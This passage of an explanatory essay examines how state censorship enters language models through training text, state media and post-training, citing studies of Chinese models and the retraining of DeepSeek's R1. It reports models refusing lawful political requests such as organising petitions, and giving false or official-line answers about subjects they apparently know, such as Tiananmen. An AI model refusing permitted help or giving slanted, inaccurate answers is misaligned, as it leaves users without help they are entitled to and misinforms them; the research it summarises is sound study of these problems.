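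Developers could instead penalise only answers that send people to help they have said they can't get. Opus's answer to the sedative patient would score fairly well because it suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription, even though it withheld the schedule. An answer that only told the patient to ask their psychiatrist would score badly. A grader could apply this rule without deciding whether the user is a doctor and without rewarding the model for giving dangerous instructions to everyone who asks.

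## Language models trained on censored text

In China, platforms can be penalised for political content that their users post, and so can the writers. The resulting text under-represents some views, and a language model trained on it picks up the imbalance. The evidence that models inherit this habit from their training text is stronger than for any of the driving or medical habits, because researchers have trained otherwise identical models on different text and compared them. But Chinese rules also bind the companies that develop models, so when a Chinese model refuses a political question, the developer is more likely to have trained it to refuse than the model is to have picked up the refusal from censored text.

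### Deletion, removal and silence

The Chinese government blocks some text itself. For example, it has blocked mainland readers from Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. It leaves much of the other censorship to technology companies, which must monitor what people post. The internet regulator can fine these companies or shut them down. Writers also censor themselves by avoiding a subject or not writing at all.

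When the state blocks a page, it is enforcing the rules, not responding to them. Platforms and writers do respond, so their removals and silences are incentive-driven, like a doctor's defensive scans. Suppose a platform pays F if it leaves up a forbidden post and loses *v* in traffic if it takes down a permitted one. If a post has probability *p* of being forbidden, removing it is cheaper whenever

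p > v/(v + F)

With v = 1 and F = 49, the platform removes every post with more than a 2% chance of being forbidden, including many legal ones. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) expect it to occur wherever a company pays more for removing too little than for removing too much.

Suppose that 500 people write in support of a policy and another 500 oppose it (invented figures). Fear keeps 300 of the opponents from writing, platforms remove 100 of the other 200 posts, and the state deletes 20 more. That leaves 500 posts in favour and 80 against. A model trained on them would predict support about six times in seven. It would do the same if all 500 opponents had posted and the state had deleted 420 of their posts, so no one could tell from the surviving text how much of the gap is due to self-censorship.

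### Two encyclopedias in one language

Baidu Baike is a Chinese online encyclopedia that had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Its editors must register their real names, and the company reviews every edit before publishing it. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, editors can cite only state media. Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous.

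Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings trained on each. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had produced both sets with the same algorithm. To measure the connotation of a word *t*, Yang and Roberts calculated

s(t) = average cos(t, a) − average cos(t, b)

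where *a* runs over a set of positive words, *b* runs over a set of negative ones, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. They did this with words from Communist Party propaganda themes, such as stability and chaos, and again with words from a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows Baidu's score minus Wikipedia's, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

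| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06* |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09* |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

The party and its heroes score much better in Baidu's version on both measures. Freedom and collective action score worse only on the propaganda themes, so Baidu's text seems to link them with chaos and decline but not to present them as bad in general. The results for dissidents were inconsistent, probably because Baidu Baike has so little about them. Two-thirds of 18 people the party denounces had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, which is much larger. Censorship may leave a model with little information about people like these, rather than with negative associations.

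Yang and Roberts then built classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled headlines for each and changing only the embeddings. The best type of classifier was 82.8% accurate with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, but the errors differed. Baidu's version rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively and those about people the party praises more positively. For instance, one headline was about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A simpler classifier labelled it negative with Baidu's embeddings but positive with Wikipedia's, and the human labellers also called it positive. These shifts were small in the best classifier, but a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen Baidu's version without noticing them.

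The driving and medical cases lack a comparison like this one. The language, the kind of text and the training method were the same, so the difference in associations almost certainly came from the text. It is less certain that censorship made the text different. People on the mainland can rarely edit Wikipedia, so the two encyclopedias have different writers, some of whom may sincerely disagree about democracy. Censorship has also affected Wikipedia. After an earlier block in 2005, even writers who still had access contributed less because they had lost readers. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of censorship. Comparing Baidu Baike entries from before and after a change in its rules would help to do so.

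### State media in the training data

Governments also add text. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 200,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset for training LLMs, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text.

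To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. This is good evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models, because text added at the end of training may influence a model more than the same text mixed into ordinary training.

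The researchers also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Human judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. An LLM judge did so 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. For questions that weren't about China, the human judges chose the Chinese answer about half the time. China's rules for AI developers don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, so the difference probably comes from the training text.

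Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, because Chinese writing might be more patriotic than English writing even without censorship. The less free a country's media were, the more answers in the local language tended to favour the government compared with answers in English. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The pattern is a correlation, but national pride can't easily explain it unless people are prouder where the press is less free.

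Languages with little text online may be the most exposed to state media. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up a substantial share of web data in several of these languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

### What Chinese models refuse

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it, and public services must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS, a research institute.

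Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of them 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

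Switching to English lowered the refusal rates, but much less than switching to a model from outside China. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't explain the difference. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one whose version predated the 2023 rules. The rules may therefore have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain its lower rate.

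The cause of a false answer can be hard to identify. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Its developer may have trained it to avoid Liu, or its training data may have contained too little about him for it to answer correctly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues asked language models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, and changed only the place so that they could isolate its effect.

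| Setting | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between otherwise identical requests. The American models' smaller gap needs an explanation other than Chinese regulation. These models may have learned from their training text that organising a petition in China can be dangerous.

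The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They were more reluctant to help with organising than with expressing an opinion even when the request supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who often tolerate criticism but suppress calls for people to act together. However, the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four could distinguish criticism from organising in 95% of cases. A developer who faces a heavy penalty for one forbidden answer, and almost none for a needless refusal, has the same reason to be overcautious as the platform with the 2% threshold. Liu and colleagues can't rule out the training text or a side effect of ordinary safety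 training as other causes.

### Inherited or imposed?

Some Chinese models contain information about censored subjects that they usually leave out of their answers, whereas gaps in the training text should leave a model without that information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that post-training suppresses information the model has already learned. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared a Qwen base model with its post-trained version and also pointed to post-training as the cause, although a DeepSeek base model showed similar signs.

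If models had learned to refuse from Chinese text, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and requests set abroad should be largest in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that the gap was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. This is partly because models dodged the request without refusing in 23% of answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. But counting those answers as refusals didn't remove the difference between the languages.

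Comparing refusals across languages is an imperfect test for censorship, because a model may also refuse more in a language it handles badly. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two Russian models refused questions about political figures very often in Russian, which looks like domestic censorship, but two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused most often in Arabic.

Some refusals come from the service running a model rather than the model itself. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports when researchers used its developer's own service, but answered all 20 through another provider. A filter on the developer's service is the likely cause. By contrast, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 model still censored its answers when they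 ran it on their own computers, so that restriction must be in the model.

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models politically sensitive pictures and questions, and recorded how often the answers promoted the Chinese government's account, for example by calling a column of tanks in Beijing a military parade. The rate rose from 5.9% in English to 16.0% in Chinese. It rose for every model, including the two that weren't Chinese, which suggests that models inherit this habit from Chinese text. The Chinese models also had a higher rate overall, 12.9% against 4.0%, mostly because of the more sensitive pictures. This could be imposed in post-training or inherited from a larger share of Chinese text. With only two foreign models for comparison, the difference wasn't statistically significant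 across models.

Across four generations of Qwen models, the share of answers promoting the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The newer models also wrote answers about four times as long, which gave them more room to repeat official claims, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the developer made censorship stricter. Human experts often disagreed about which answers counted, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

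### Retraining a model to answer freely

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other companies could retrain it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version called R1 1776. According to eWeek, Perplexity's experts identified about 300 subjects that censors might restrict, and the company then trained the model on prompts about them. Naseh and colleagues put the number of prompts at 40,000. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, the original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed the financial risks, including Chinese export bans.

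Perplexity tested its R1 1776 model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, according to the description published with the model. Human annotators and LLM judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers. This is a better test than counting refusals, because only 2.7% of the roughly 10,000 censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from the original R1 were open refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China.

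Microsoft made its own version of R1 using about 350,000 examples in several languages, on subjects where biases had been reported in R1, and 110,000 safety examples, according to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft report that it responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked subjects. That is 2.2 times the original's rate, which implies that R1 responded to about 45%. R1 1776 matched Microsoft's version on this measure, but Microsoft's scored 1.3 times as high on satisfaction with the answers.

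Both companies tested their own products, and neither test measures the slant the models inherited from their training text. Researchers could measure it by asking the retrained models about Chinese leaders in Chinese and in English, as Waight and colleagues did with commercial models. If the Chinese answers were still more favourable, retraining would have removed the imposed censorship but left the inherited slant.

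### Whose norms?

Critics can object that Perplexity replaced Chinese norms with American ones. It named the model after the year of American independence and calls its answers "unbiased". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes the related point that there is no neutral model underneath R1's censorship. On this view, each retrainer installs a different set of norms.

The objection has some force for questions of value, such as whether Taiwan ought to be independent, but much less for questions of fact. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 doesn't depend on American values, so a model that answers correctly isn't taking America's side. On questions of value, Yang and Roberts doubt that anyone can define an unbiased attitude to democracy, but they can imagine training text that doesn't exclude ideas in advance. By that standard, a retrained model should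 be able to give both Beijing's and Taipei's best arguments about Taiwan, and testers could ask it for both.

Retrained models should also be checked for bias in the other direction. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how often models complied with requests about harmless claims and about factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones, while Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% and 83%. The benchmark attributes Claude's lower score on harmless claims to general political caution. But if a retrained model showed a similar pattern, it would be worth investigating whether the retrainer had overcorrected.

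### Western law and training text

Western law affects training text too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports filtering the model's Russian data by topic because legal suppression of other views had made the text on some subjects one-sided. It also cites the European Union's ban on broadcasting and distributing several Russian state outlets, and a Latvian regulator's blocks on related websites.

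Filtering out whole topics probably goes further than a ban on distributing particular outlets requires. But it isn't a clear case of over-removal, because the developers were mainly concerned about propaganda, not penalties. The filter also can't supply what Russians were afraid to write. In the example with 80 critical posts and 500 favourable ones, deleting 420 favourable posts would leave 80 of each, but the training data would still lack the 300 posts that opponents didn't write.

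The platform's 2% threshold could also arise outside China, because any law that punishes a website for leaving up illegal posts, but not for taking down legal ones, gives it a reason to remove too much. If a developer trained a moderation model on that website's decisions, the model would keep the low threshold even in countries without such a law, as a clone of a defensive doctor would. Training the model on labels from independent reviewers who judged only whether each post was illegal would avoid this, much as outcome labels do in medicine.

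### Models that anyone can download

A government can order a foreign chatbot service to change or leave, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek's R1 has the same built-in restrictions whether it runs on a laptop in Brussels or a server in Beijing. Blocking DeepSeek's app would not stop a local company from building a product on R1, perhaps without telling its customers. Some of the censorship also carries over when developers train other models on R1's answers, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

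The effects can extend to questions that aren't about politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. In the study of company reports, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, so those refusals may have come from a filter there rather than from the models. A foreign bank would need to run the models on its own systems to find out whether they still refused.

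Few developers publish their training text, so researchers can rarely inspect it. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX because it is open. For commercial models, they could only test whether the models completed distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training text. Excluding Chinese models would not be enough to avoid censorship bias. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested and warns that Chinese speakers abroad can receive information distorted for readers in China.

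Open weights also let other companies fix a model. Perplexity and Microsoft could retrain R1 without DeepSeek's permission, which they couldn't have done if it were available only through DeepSeek's own service. But anyone who keeps using the original R1 still gets its restrictions.
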